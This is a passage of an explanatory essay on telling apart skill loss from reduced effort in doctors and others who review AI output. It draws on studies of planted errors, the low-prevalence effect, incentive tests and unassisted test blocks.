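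With heatmaps, the two counts fell to 32 and 31 out of 180, which is further evidence that the radiologists could often have resisted the wrong advice. But the heatmap session came last, so practice may have contributed. AuntMinnieEurope notes that the study had only six readers, half of its mammograms showed cancer, and its AI was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. The study shows that radiologists defer to wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so at work. Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

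### The low-prevalence effect

Planting errors too often creates a problem of its own, because people are better at finding things that turn up often. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

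Most of this is a change of criterion. People who rarely find anything demand more evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. For example, suppose the false-alarm rate was 5 percent when targets were common and about 0.5 percent when they were rare. Catch rates of 93 and 70 percent would then both give a d′ of about 3.1.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in d′ was small and could have been due to chance. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, people searching for rare targets also tend to give up sooner, which is a form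 of reduced effort.

A doctor who reviews letters from a very accurate AI is in the same position. Their catch rate could fall because errors have become rare and they now want stronger evidence before sending a letter back, even if they read as carefully as before and can tell faulty letters from correct ones just as well.

Wolfe and colleagues counteracted the effect by inserting a short burst of images in which targets were common and telling people after each one whether they had been right. People remained readier to report targets after targets became rare again. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, replicated this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 percent of the ordinary screens. Some students got a burst of 50 extra screens halfway through, half of them with a T. Others got 50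 extra screens scattered throughout, all with a T. Both groups caught more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra screens, and neither method was significantly better.

Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to better searching rather than a looser criterion, because false alarms did not increase. But fewer than 2.2 percent of the screens without a T produced a false alarm, so a small shift in criterion would be hard to detect. The benefit also may not be large in practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets was no better for sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

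Feedback on every item can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that it shifted the criterion further. They suggest that people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing become even less inclined to report anything. Feedback at the end of each block had no reliable effect, though all the evidence on that came from one publication. A tester who wants to measure doctors without changing their behavior should probably withhold the results until the test is over.

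### How many errors to plant

A tester who plants few errors has to wait a long time for a usable score. If a doctor reviews 25 letters a day and 1 percent of them contain a planted error, collecting results on 100 planted errors takes 400 working days. At 20 percent it takes 20 days, but the doctor's job is then different because one letter in five contains a planted error.

Even a moderate rate of planted errors can change how much a doctor checks. In the earlier example with V = 100, the skilled doctor didn't check, because a 2-minute check had an expected benefit of 1.8 minutes. If the hospital plants errors in another 3 percent of letters, the total error rate rises from 2 to 5 percent and the expected benefit rises to 4.5 minutes. A doctor who notices the change, and cares as much about planted errors as real ones, will start checking. The doctor will then have a high catch rate and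 look conscientious, and the hospital won't learn that the doctor had been approving letters unread before the test.

The radiology experiments planted far more errors than this. In both mammography studies, about 30 percent of the advice was wrong in the cases that counted. Experiments with such high error rates can show how wrong advice affects readers, but not how readers behave with an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases.

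One solution is to plant errors at two rates. The tester plants them sparsely for several months to measure the doctor's everyday performance, then in a short, dense burst with feedback to measure performance when the doctor expects errors. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rise in the burst while d′ stays the same, the doctor has mostly changed their criterion. If d′ rises, the doctor had probably been checking less than they could. If d′ stays low, the doctor may have lost skill, but they may also be deferring to the AI or still not trying.

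### What the scores leave open

A score shows only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the tester planted. Litvak acknowledges nobody knows how the 100 errors in the psychology papers compare with those in real papers. The hospital has the same problem if it plants wrong drugs but most of the AI's errors are omitted follow-up appointments.

Planting can even widen the gap between the score and real performance. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Doctors who keep meeting planted drug errors may likewise learn to study the drug list and pay no more attention to the rest of the document. Their scores would then improve every month while they kept missing errors about appointments.

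Even if the tester chooses the errors well, a catch rate doesn't show whether a reviewer has lost skill or is making less effort. A reviewer who skips drafts could get the same score as one who has lost skill.

A tester could learn a little more by adding some glaring errors, such as a letter that describes a different patient. Anyone who reads the letter should notice, so the catch rate on these errors roughly measures the checking rate. A would catch about 45 percent of them and B about 90 percent. But a doctor who reads the first paragraph of every letter and skips the drug list would also catch most glaring errors and few subtle ones, and so would look like B. To tell this doctor from B, the tester has to change something about the work, such as what the doctor gains by catching an error, and then plant the same kinds of error again.

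## Raising the stakes and measuring recovery

A reward can make a doctor try harder this afternoon, but it cannot teach them much by then. If a doctor's catch rate jumps as soon as catching errors pays, the doctor probably had the skill all along. The incentive-recovery test relies on this. In the hospital, it could work as follows:

1. Plant errors in one set of letters and measure the doctor's catch rate and false-alarm rate under ordinary conditions.
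2. Raise the stakes. The hospital might pay 20 dollars for each faulty letter the doctor catches and deduct 20 for each correct letter they send back.
3. Measure both rates again on a second set, with different letters but the same kinds of error.
4. Have a comparison group of doctors review both sets without any change in the stakes.

In each group, half the doctors should start with one set and half with the other, so that differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out. The comparison group shows how much people improve just by taking the test twice.

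### "Can't do" or "won't do"

School psychologists use a version of this test when a pupil scores badly. They distinguish a "skill deficit", where the pupil cannot do the sums and needs teaching, from a "performance deficit", where the pupil could do them but doesn't and needs a reason to try.

*Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions* (Dufrene, Witt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Duhon and colleagues (2004) tested this idea. Duhon's team offered pupils a reward for reaching a set score. They classed those who reached it as having a performance deficit and the rest as having a skill deficit. They then alternated extra instruction with rewards for improvement. Instruction helped the pupils with skill deficits, and rewards helped those with performance deficits. This is good evidence for the method, because the diagnosis predicted which remedy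 would work.

The school version often offers help as well as a reward, unlike the hospital test above. *The Role of Assessment in Identifying Effective Teaching Interventions* (Hafen, 2013) describes how Duhon and colleagues gave one pupil a table of multiplication facts. If help raises a score that a reward did not, the tester has direct evidence of a missing skill instead of having to infer it from the failed reward. Hafen tried rewards, prompts and combinations of the two with young children, and found an effective intervention for 20 of 23 tasks. A hospital could similarly give its doctors an hour's practice at comparing drug lists with charts and see whether that works better than the bonus.

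Some schools need a quicker answer. Healey, in *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, provides a one-page form on which a teacher enters the pupil's ordinary score, the pass mark and the score when the pupil is offered an incentive to beat their ordinary one. The form then uses a cut-off of 15 percent. These are its three worked examples, all with a pass mark of 77:

| Ordinary score | Score with incentive | Gain | Diagnosis |
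|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 60% | Motivation |
| 50 | 55 | 10% | Skill |
| 50 | 65 | 30% | Both |

The "both" category is a sensible addition because it fits the reviewer who has lost skill and also stopped checking. In the earlier predictions, this reviewer's catch rate doubled from 20 to 40 percent but stayed low.

The 15 percent cut-off is much harder to defend. Healey cites no evidence for it, and it can give odd results because it applies to the gain relative to the starting score. A doctor who goes from catching 10 percent of errors to 12 percent has gained 20 percent, which counts as a sign of low motivation. A doctor who goes from 80 to 90 percent has halved their misses but gained only 12.5 percent, which counts as a skill problem.

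Chance can also produce a gain of 15 percent. If a doctor's true catch rate is 40 percent both before and after the bonus, and each set contains 100 planted errors, chance alone will produce an apparent gain at least that large about one time in five. If only 10 of a hospital's 100 doctors have withdrawn effort, the test might correctly flag all 10 but also flag 18 of the other 90, making nearly two-thirds of its "motivation" diagnoses wrong.

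*False Discovery Rates When Engaging in Skill Versus Performance Deficit Analysis* (2020) examined this problem with school tests of reading and arithmetic. For reading, alternating twice between ordinary and rewarded sessions kept the error rate reasonably low. Subtraction required three alternations, and no design was good enough for multiplication. A single comparison with a fixed cut-off is therefore not enough to diagnose a pupil reliably, and there is no reason to expect it to work better for doctors.

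Repeating the test before offering a reward also helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of repetition. In *Skill Performance Assessment for Kindergarten Reading Screening Measures*, nine children had a total of 13 scores below the benchmark. Nine of those scores reached the benchmark when the children retook the test without a reward, and only two more did when the researchers added a goal and a reward. A tester who had offered the reward on the first retest could have credited it with all 11 improvements.

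### Late bonuses in tests of attention

A pupil who fails a reading test may never have learned to read well. Experiments on sustained attention avoid this problem by starting with people who can do a task and having them continue until their performance declines. In one experiment, by Reteig and colleagues, 21 people watched a screen for 80 minutes. A line appeared every two seconds for 0.15 seconds, and they had to press a button if it was short, which happened 20 percent of the time. The researchers had adjusted the length of the short line for each person so that everyone could reach an accuracy of at least 80 percent. After an hour, they announced an unexpected bonus of 30 euros for anyone who did better than 65 percent of the other participants.

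Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Attention for a Prolonged Duration Affects Dynamic Organizations*, reanalysed the data. Catch rates had declined during the first hour and recovered in the ten minutes after the announcement, but the recovery didn't last. Response times improved a little, though this could have been due to chance. Participants said they were as motivated as at the start, but they still disliked the task much more than they had then.

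False alarms stayed flat throughout the session, so participants probably did not catch more short lines just by pressing the button more readily. But false alarms were rare, so a small shift in criterion could have gone unnoticed.

Nobody forgets how to compare two lines in an hour, so this experiment shows what recovery can look like when there is no skill loss at all. Even then, the bonus did not restore performance for long. A tester should keep this in mind when a reviewer recovers only partially. The simplest measure is the share of the decline that the higher stakes reverse:

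share recovered = (R − B) / (F − B)

Here F is the reviewer's former catch rate, B is the rate before the stakes rose, and R is the rate afterwards. If a doctor used to catch 81 percent of errors, now catches 40 percent, and reaches 60 percent with a bonus, the share is 20/41, or about half. As long as the doctor's criterion has not changed, at least that share of the decline was not skill loss. The rest could be due to skill loss, fatigue, or a bonus too small to bring out full effort.

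Psychologists do not agree on why attention declines. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this a central problem, still unsolved after more than 75 years of research. According to some theories, people use up a limited supply of attention and need rest to restore it. In the opportunity-cost theory, they turn their attention to something else, such as daydreaming, once the task no longer seems worth it. A bonus should reverse the decline if the opportunity-cost theory is right, but not if the supply has run out.

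In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish reduced effort from lost ability by giving participants 18 dollars and changing how they could lose it. Participants saw a stream of photographs, one about every 0.8 seconds. They had to press a button for city scenes, which made up 90 percent of the photographs, and not press for mountains. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose all 18 dollars if they pressed for one particular mountain with a green outline. The researchers told them this mountain could appear at any time, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

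With small losses, d′ fell by about 0.08 per minute, or 0.8 over ten minutes. An earlier study by the same group had found the same pattern with rewards, which raised overall performance but did not stop it declining. When people faced a single large loss instead, those who had already done the task once showed no significant decline. Esterman and colleagues suggest that small losses become less motivating as the session goes on because people have less left to lose. The large loss stays at 18 dollars until the green mountain appears.

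The result was less consistent among people who faced the large loss in their first session. d′ fell by 0.105 per minute in one group and did not decline significantly in another. Each group had only 17 or 18 people, and ten minutes is much shorter than a working day. The opportunity-cost theory therefore explains part of the decline but probably not all of it.

Practice can also inflate a recovery. In these experiments, one group did the task first without any reward and then with the large loss, and its average d′ rose from 2.87 to 3.76. Another group faced the large loss both times, and its average d′ rose from 3.05 to 3.36. The second group's increase could be chance, but if it reflects practice, about a third of the first group's improvement may also have come from practice.

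The most useful lesson for the hospital is to make a large reward or penalty depend on one letter, which could be any in the set, so that the stakes stay the same until the end. If the hospital instead offers a bonus for catching 15 errors out of 20, a doctor can relax after catching 15 or give up after missing six.

### Watching people work

Evaluation can raise the stakes even when no money is involved. Organisational psychologists distinguish typical performance, what people do on an ordinary day, from maximum performance, what they do for a short time when they know someone is evaluating them. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, measured both in 138 students who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on two computer retailers' websites. The students worked alone, with games and the internet available. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in, watched them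 for five minutes and left.

The students spent 82 percent of their time on the task while someone was watching, compared with 70 percent before and 59 percent after. The number of correct prices they found per minute rose from 0.65 to 0.87, then fell to 0.70 when they were alone again. Because the improvement mostly disappeared once the experimenter left, practice is unlikely to explain most of it.

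The students' output also reflected their knowledge more closely when they were observed. Its correlation with their scores on a knowledge test was 0.33 before the experimenter came in, 0.50 during the visit and 0.25 afterwards. When everyone is trying hard, effort varies less, so differences in output depend more on knowledge. A hospital that wants to know which doctors have lost skill should therefore compare their catch rates under high stakes rather than on an ordinary day.

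### Why pay does little without skill

*Capital and Labor Effects in a Recall Task* (Rydval, 2005) outlines Camerer and Hogarth's (1999) explanation of when incentives work, which compares a mental task to factory production. Knowledge and ability are the capital, and effort is the labour. Pay increases effort, but more effort achieves little without the right knowledge and ability, just as extra workers add little to a factory that lacks machines.

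In the checking model, too, the same extra work catches more errors when the doctor is better at spotting them. If a bonus raises the share of letters doctors check from 45 to 90 percent, a doctor who spots 90 percent of the errors in the letters they check will catch about 40 more errors in every 100. A doctor who spots 45 percent will catch about 20 more.

Rydval tested the idea on data from Libby and Lipe (1992), who asked 117 auditing students to memorise a list of 28 internal controls, the procedures companies use to prevent errors and fraud, and then recall as many as they could. One group knew only of a flat fee of 2 dollars. The other two groups could also earn 10 cents for each control they recalled and 5 dollars for finishing in the top five. One of these groups heard about the extra money before memorising the list, and the other just before recalling it.

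Rydval divided the students by how much accounting they had studied and whether they had any auditing experience. The table shows the average number of controls they recalled.

| Payment | Less knowledge | More knowledge | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 8.9 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Extra pay, announced before recalling | 7.5 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Extra pay, announced before memorising | 11.1 | 13.2 | 12.3 |

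The extra pay significantly improved recall among the students with more knowledge. Among the students with less knowledge, any differences could have been due to chance. The contrast was greatest when students heard about the extra pay just before recalling the list. Less knowledgeable students in that group spent longer trying to remember than those on the flat fee (805 seconds against 712) but recalled no more.

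Camerer and Hogarth predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The subgroups had between 15 and 26 students, and Rydval found no significant difference in how much students at the two knowledge levels responded to pay. But Rydval cites two other studies in which higher pay helped people with greater ability more. All of this research compares people who know more with people who know less. None of it followed people who had lost a skill, and a doctor who is out of practice might respond differently from a student who never learned.

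Incentives can also fail to raise the scores of people who have plenty of skill. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy and colleagues (2019) offered high school pupils in the United States and Shanghai money for doing well on a mathematics test. The pupils learned about the money just before the test, too late to study. The American pupils' scores rose substantially, which suggests that their ordinary scores understated what they knew. The Shanghai pupils' scores did not rise, but these pupils were more likely to have been trying hard already. A teacher who mechanically applied the 15 percent rule would diagnose a skill deficit in the Shanghai pupils, who were some of the best in the world at mathematics.

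### Incentives for people who work with AI

Few experiments have raised the stakes for people who review AI output. In the film quiz described earlier, a modest incentive restored less than half of the accuracy people lost through access to bad AI advice. Two larger or more elaborate experiments found even smaller effects on accuracy.

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) started from the argument that people who earn the same whether they think or copy the AI will often copy it, even when they would do better alone. This argument is much like the checking inequality. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's answer and confidence level, and could either accept the answer or identify the object themselves.

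The researchers divided participants into three groups of 60. Everyone could earn the same maximum payout, but for two groups part of it was a bonus for solving photographs themselves.

| Payment for a correct answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pence | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3 pence, plus 3 if they solved it themselves | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
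| 3 pence, plus 6 if they solved it themselves and the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer without trying, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report that even differences of one percentage point are statistically significant. That is hard to believe, because each group gave only about 1,500 answers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly two points. The rise in accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 percent on photographs where people tend to beat the AI is more convincing, and suggests that some participants had been accepting wrong answers they could have corrected.

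Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve a photograph and then submitting the AI's answer. This sequence occurred 38.2 percent of the time in the group with a bonus on every photograph, compared with 17.1 percent in the group without a bonus. Part of the difference may be honest agreement, since people who solve more photographs will agree with the AI more often. But several participants said they did it for the money. A hospital that paid doctors for opening patients' charts would have the same problem. Doctors would open many more charts but perhaps catch no more errors, so the hospital should pay them for catching errors instead.

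Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment closer to the hospital's problem. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had actually written these figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

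The experiment varied three things. Half of the participants could win a bonus of 75 pence if they finished in the top 10 percent for accuracy. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged a wrong one. For half, the AI's first three figures were all wrong instead of all correct.

The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, missed errors or false alarms. With so many participants, a large effect would very likely have shown up. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have been doing their best already, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. The last two explanations are plausible, because an average participant had a one-in-ten chance of earning 75 pence, which is worth 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95.

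Lack of skill also limited performance on some of the tables. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors in which digits were wrong, but only 31 percent of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. They had read a short tutorial on these rules minutes earlier, and a bonus could not give them expertise they had never had. An average over all four errors could hide an improvement on one type, so a tester should report the effect of the bonus separately for each type.

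The AI's early mistakes made no meaningful difference either, but having to type in the right figure did. People who had to do this flagged fewer figures, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. They seem to have used a stricter criterion, wanting more evidence before they took on the extra work. A hospital that makes doctors fill in a form for each letter they send back could have the same effect, so it could try removing the form before paying a bonus.

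### What people say about stakes

An easier approach is to ask reviewers whether they check more when more is at stake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when a task was unimportant, when they were short of time or when the AI had done well so far. One said that for high-value tasks they would "not directly use the output the AI gives me". Another admitted they knew they should check more and called it a problem of discipline.

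These answers help explain why people stop checking. They fit the idea that reviewers weigh whether checking is worth the effort, and they could help a hospital choose which stakes to raise. But interviews cannot establish how much people check, or how well. Some of the users realized they had been careless only after something went wrong, and one said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote all their code. That person may have been reporting reduced effort, lost skill or both.

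Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when it made an automatic check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed it while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. If these people had told an interviewer that they checked carefully, they would have been sincere. A tester should therefore follow up on what reviewers say about their own effort by planting errors.

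### When recovery is misleading

A higher catch rate may reflect only a lower threshold for flagging errors, so the test also counts false alarms. But more false alarms do not necessarily mean that the recovery is false, because a doctor who reads more letters will also wrongly flag more correct ones.

The doctor from the first section who approved half of the letters unread would double their catch rate to 80 percent and their false-alarm rate to 5 percent by reading every letter. If the doctor had instead reached 80 percent just by lowering their criterion, d′ would have stayed at 1.71 and the false-alarm rate would have risen to about 19 percent. It is safest to penalize false alarms as well. Esterman and colleagues did this by counting a withheld press for a mountain only if the person had pressed the button for the city before it, so people could not keep their money by never pressing.

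Extra time can also produce a recovery if lack of practice has only made the doctor slower. The tester can detect this by recording the time spent on each letter or by repeating the test with a realistic time limit.

Announcing a bonus can also change how many errors reviewers expect. If a hospital suddenly offers its doctors money for finding faulty letters, they may conclude that faulty letters are common and check more for that reason, even if they don't care about the money. Their recovery would still show that they had the skill, but the hospital would be wrong to conclude that it has to keep paying. Telling the doctors the error rate in the same words before both sets of letters removes most of this difference in expectations.

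### When a failure to recover is misleading

If the catch rate does not rise, the bonus may have been too small. If the doctor also opened no more charts and spent no more time on each letter, the bonus probably failed to increase effort, and the tester has learned nothing about skill. Trying several amounts also helps, since doctors may start checking only above some threshold. If the catch rate is flat at $5 and $20 but jumps at $100, the smaller amounts were too low.

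A better check is to offer the same bonus to doctors who are known to have the skill but skim in their daily work, such as recent graduates of a course on drug errors. If their catch rates rise sharply and the other doctors' do not, the bonus was evidently large enough to motivate at least some people. Skill loss then becomes a more likely explanation for why the other doctors did not improve.

Doctors may also doubt that the hospital will pay the reward, or think they have no chance of winning it, as may have happened with the top-10-percent bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The tester can pay out promptly after a short practice round and ask the doctors afterwards whether they thought they could earn the money. A target based on each doctor's own previous score, as in the school test, is more believable than a contest with colleagues.

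High stakes can make people nervous enough to perform worse. Klehe and Anderson's students worked harder while the experimenter watched, but they searched less efficiently than they did later, when they were alone again. This only hints that pressure hurt their performance, since they also had more practice by then. A tester who suspects that pressure is a problem can compare a moderate reward with a very large one. If the catch rate rises with the moderate reward and drops with the large one, the doctor has the skill but cannot use it well under pressure. Paying the bonus without a supervisor watching may also help.

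People cannot recover if their performance has hardly declined. *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* reports a 140-minute attention task with rewards from minute 20 to 40 and again from minute 100 to 120. The later reward improved accuracy and speed, but the earlier one improved neither, perhaps because people were still fresh and close to their best. To leave room for improvement, the tester should plant errors that reviewers ordinarily catch about half the time. The tester also needs a record of each doctor's past performance, because a catch rate that stays at 60 percent when the stakes rise does not indicate lost skill in a doctor who has never done better.

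A doctor may pass all of these checks by believing in the bonus, wanting it and reading every letter closely, and still miss most of the errors. This does not prove skill loss, because the doctor may be deferring to the AI. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of their participants a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of its errors. To find out what such people can do on their own, the tester has to remove the AI's answer.

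## Test blocks with the AI switched off

In an unassisted test block, the reviewer judges a set of cases with the AI switched off, so deference to the AI cannot explain a miss. If a doctor who misses most of the AI's errors does well without it, the doctor still has the skill. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have lost the skill, may not be trying, or may still be waiting for cues that the AI no longer provides.

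Switching the AI off doesn't guarantee full effort. Some doctors will concentrate harder because they know nothing else will catch their mistakes. Others will be used to quick answers and find the work tedious.

Switching off an AI that drafts letters is more awkward than switching off software that draws boxes on a video, because without the draft the doctor has nothing to review. Asking the doctor to write the letter instead would test different skills from checking one. The tester could stay closer to the real job by showing the doctor a patient's chart and a list of ten drugs, some of which the ward team has stopped, and asking which ones the patient should be taking. Rejecting a stopped drug counts as a catch and rejecting a current one as a false alarm, so the tester can calculate d′ as before. Passing off the AI's drafts as a colleague's work would not be enough, because the doctor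 could defer to the colleague.

### Baselines, comparison groups and matched cases

One block shows what a doctor can do today. To tell whether a low score reflects lost skill, the tester also needs a baseline score from a similar block that the doctor took before using the AI. A hospital that has already installed the system can't go back and collect that baseline.

The tester also needs a comparison group of doctors who carry on without the AI. Their scores show how much performance would have changed anyway, for example because the patients became sicker or the doctors got used to the test. The conclusion depends on which comparison group the tester chooses. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which people later judge 70 percent of claims correctly if they practised with an AI, 70 percent if they practised without one, and 60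 percent if they did something unrelated. Practice with the AI is then as good as ordinary practice and better than none. Neither comparison shows whether anyone got worse, so the tester still needs the baseline.

The cases in each block should be new to the doctor but equally difficult. As in the incentive-recovery test, half the doctors should start with each set, so that a harder second set doesn't look like lost skill.

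Losing a tool can also distract or annoy people. If the screen changes only for the doctors who had the AI, their scores may drop for that reason. The comparison group should therefore lose something at the same moment, such as a panel of reference notes.

The order of cases with and without the AI also matters. In an experiment that Trattner describes, people completed a practice session and then judged eight health claims, always with the AI's answer on the first four and without it on the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 69.2 percent in one group and from 92.1 to 64.3 percent in another. Trattner warns that fatigue or the effects of earlier claims could have contributed to the drop. Randomizing which claims came with the AI's answer would have solved this problem.

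A drop in accuracy when the AI is switched off is not evidence of skill loss, even if it is measured perfectly. Someone who has always judged 65 percent of claims correctly on their own, and gets 90 percent right with an AI, will drop by 25 points without it even though their skill hasn't changed.

### Three experiments on giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In each experiment, one group worked through practice problems with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked through them alone. The researchers had given the chatbot the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups three more problems to solve unaided.

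Participants earned a flat fee of $2.60 or $3.40 however well they did, and could skip any problem by clicking a button. The researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, and therefore interpret skipping as a deliberate decision not to engage.

The first experiment used fraction problems such as (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4). People who had practised with the AI solved 57 percent of the test problems and skipped 20 percent. Those who had practised alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

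These figures have a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI.

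By a rough calculation, if the groups were equally able at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have been too weak to pass without help. If those 44 solved 10 percent of the test problems, the others in the AI group must have solved about 72 percent, almost as many as the people who worked alone. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence that using the AI made anyone worse.

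The second experiment fixed this by giving 667 people three easy problems before the AI was available and excluding those who solved none. The researchers excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7 and 12.9 percent. They also gave the people who worked alone a sidebar of worked solutions, and removed it when they removed the chatbot. The AI group solved 71 percent of the test problems and the other group 77 percent. The difference in skipping, 10 against 7 percent, could have been due to chance.

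The gap in solving was about a third as large as in the first experiment, which suggests that the exclusions had inflated the earlier result. Both fraction experiments also reused a practice problem as one of the three test problems. This may have favored people who worked alone, because they had tried the problem themselves, while people with the AI might only have copied the answer.

The third experiment gave 201 people reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The AI group solved 76 percent of the test questions and skipped 8 percent, compared with 89 percent and 1 percent for those who had worked alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

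### How much of the gap came from skipping?

The reported averages roughly separate skipped problems from wrong answers. In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80 percent of the problems and solved 57 percent, so they got about 71 percent of their attempts right. The other group attempted 89 percent and solved 74 percent, so they got about 83 percent right.

If the AI group had attempted 89 percent of the problems with no change in their accuracy, they would have solved about 63 percent. That is 6 points more than they did, out of a gap of 17. If the people who worked alone had skipped problems as often as the AI group, their score would have been 7 or 8 points lower. Either way, skipping accounts for roughly 40 percent of the gap. The table shows the same calculations for all three experiments.

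| Experiment | Solved (with AI earlier / without) | Skipped | Correct among attempted problems | Share of gap due to skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% | About 40% |
| 2: fractions, with pretest | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% | About 40% |
| 3: reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% | Nearly half |

The rest of the gap has several possible explanations besides lost skill. People can attempt a problem half-heartedly, and nobody in these experiments earned more for getting it right. A participant who typed the first fraction that came to mind would have counted as trying and failing.

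The people who had worked alone also had more practice. They had just solved about a dozen problems themselves and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. They may have improved while the AI group stayed the same, since adults are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in about 15 minutes.

Comparing accuracy only on attempted problems can also mislead, because people choose what to attempt. If the AI group skipped the problems they found hardest, their accuracy looks better than it would have been on the full set. In the first experiment, the uneven exclusions had the opposite effect because they left more weak performers in the AI group.

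Skipping is also not a pure measure of effort. Someone who doubts they can solve a problem has a good reason to skip it, just as the unskilled doctor in the checking model had a good reason not to check. The 40 percent is therefore an estimate of how much skipping contributed, whatever people's reasons for skipping.

Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference alone doesn't show that encouraging hints would help. People who had access to the AI but reported never using it solved 89 percent, 12 percentage points more than the group without access. Neither group had help from the AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who turns help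 down.

For the hospital, the biggest limitation is that the participants were solving problems rather than reviewing an AI's work. They also took the test right after losing the AI, and the researchers don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Paying for accuracy

Some of the giving up may be due to the flat fee. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) paid their 132 participants $9 plus up to $3.50 for performance. Participants solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help from a simulated AI, and then alone again.

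One group could ask the AI to reveal the positions of three objects in each puzzle. In the final block, this group did about as well as the people who had never had an AI. Another group could ask for only one and did slightly worse than the people without an AI, though the difference could have been due to chance.

When participants were paid for accuracy and the AI was helpful, they showed no clear deficit after it was switched off. This fits the idea that flat pay made the results on fractions and reading worse, but doesn't prove it. The tasks were different, participants lost part of a point each time they asked for help, and groups of 42 to 47 people are too small to rule out a modest drop.

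People who often asked the AI for help did worse than people who started at a similar level but never used it. They placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Someone who had merely stopped trying would probably have answered faster. But these people chose to ask for help, and whatever made them ask may also have made them slower to learn.

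*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reduces this problem by randomly varying the price of help. Between the first and last unaided blocks, people with no AI improved by 1.95 correct items per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. The evidence that these gains really differ is weak. If they do, people with cheap help learned less rather than lost skill, since all three groups improved.

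A hospital that tested its doctors only once could easily mistake slower learning for skill loss. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers, most of them junior, to write code with a Python library that was new to them, so they had no skill with it to lose. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, the 52 participants took a quiz without AI a few minutes later. Those who had used AI for the coding task averaged 50 percent, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors in code. Reviewers do similar work, so the result is a reason for concern about junior staff who start their careers with AI, but it does not show that experienced reviewers forget what they know.

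### Testing again after a delay

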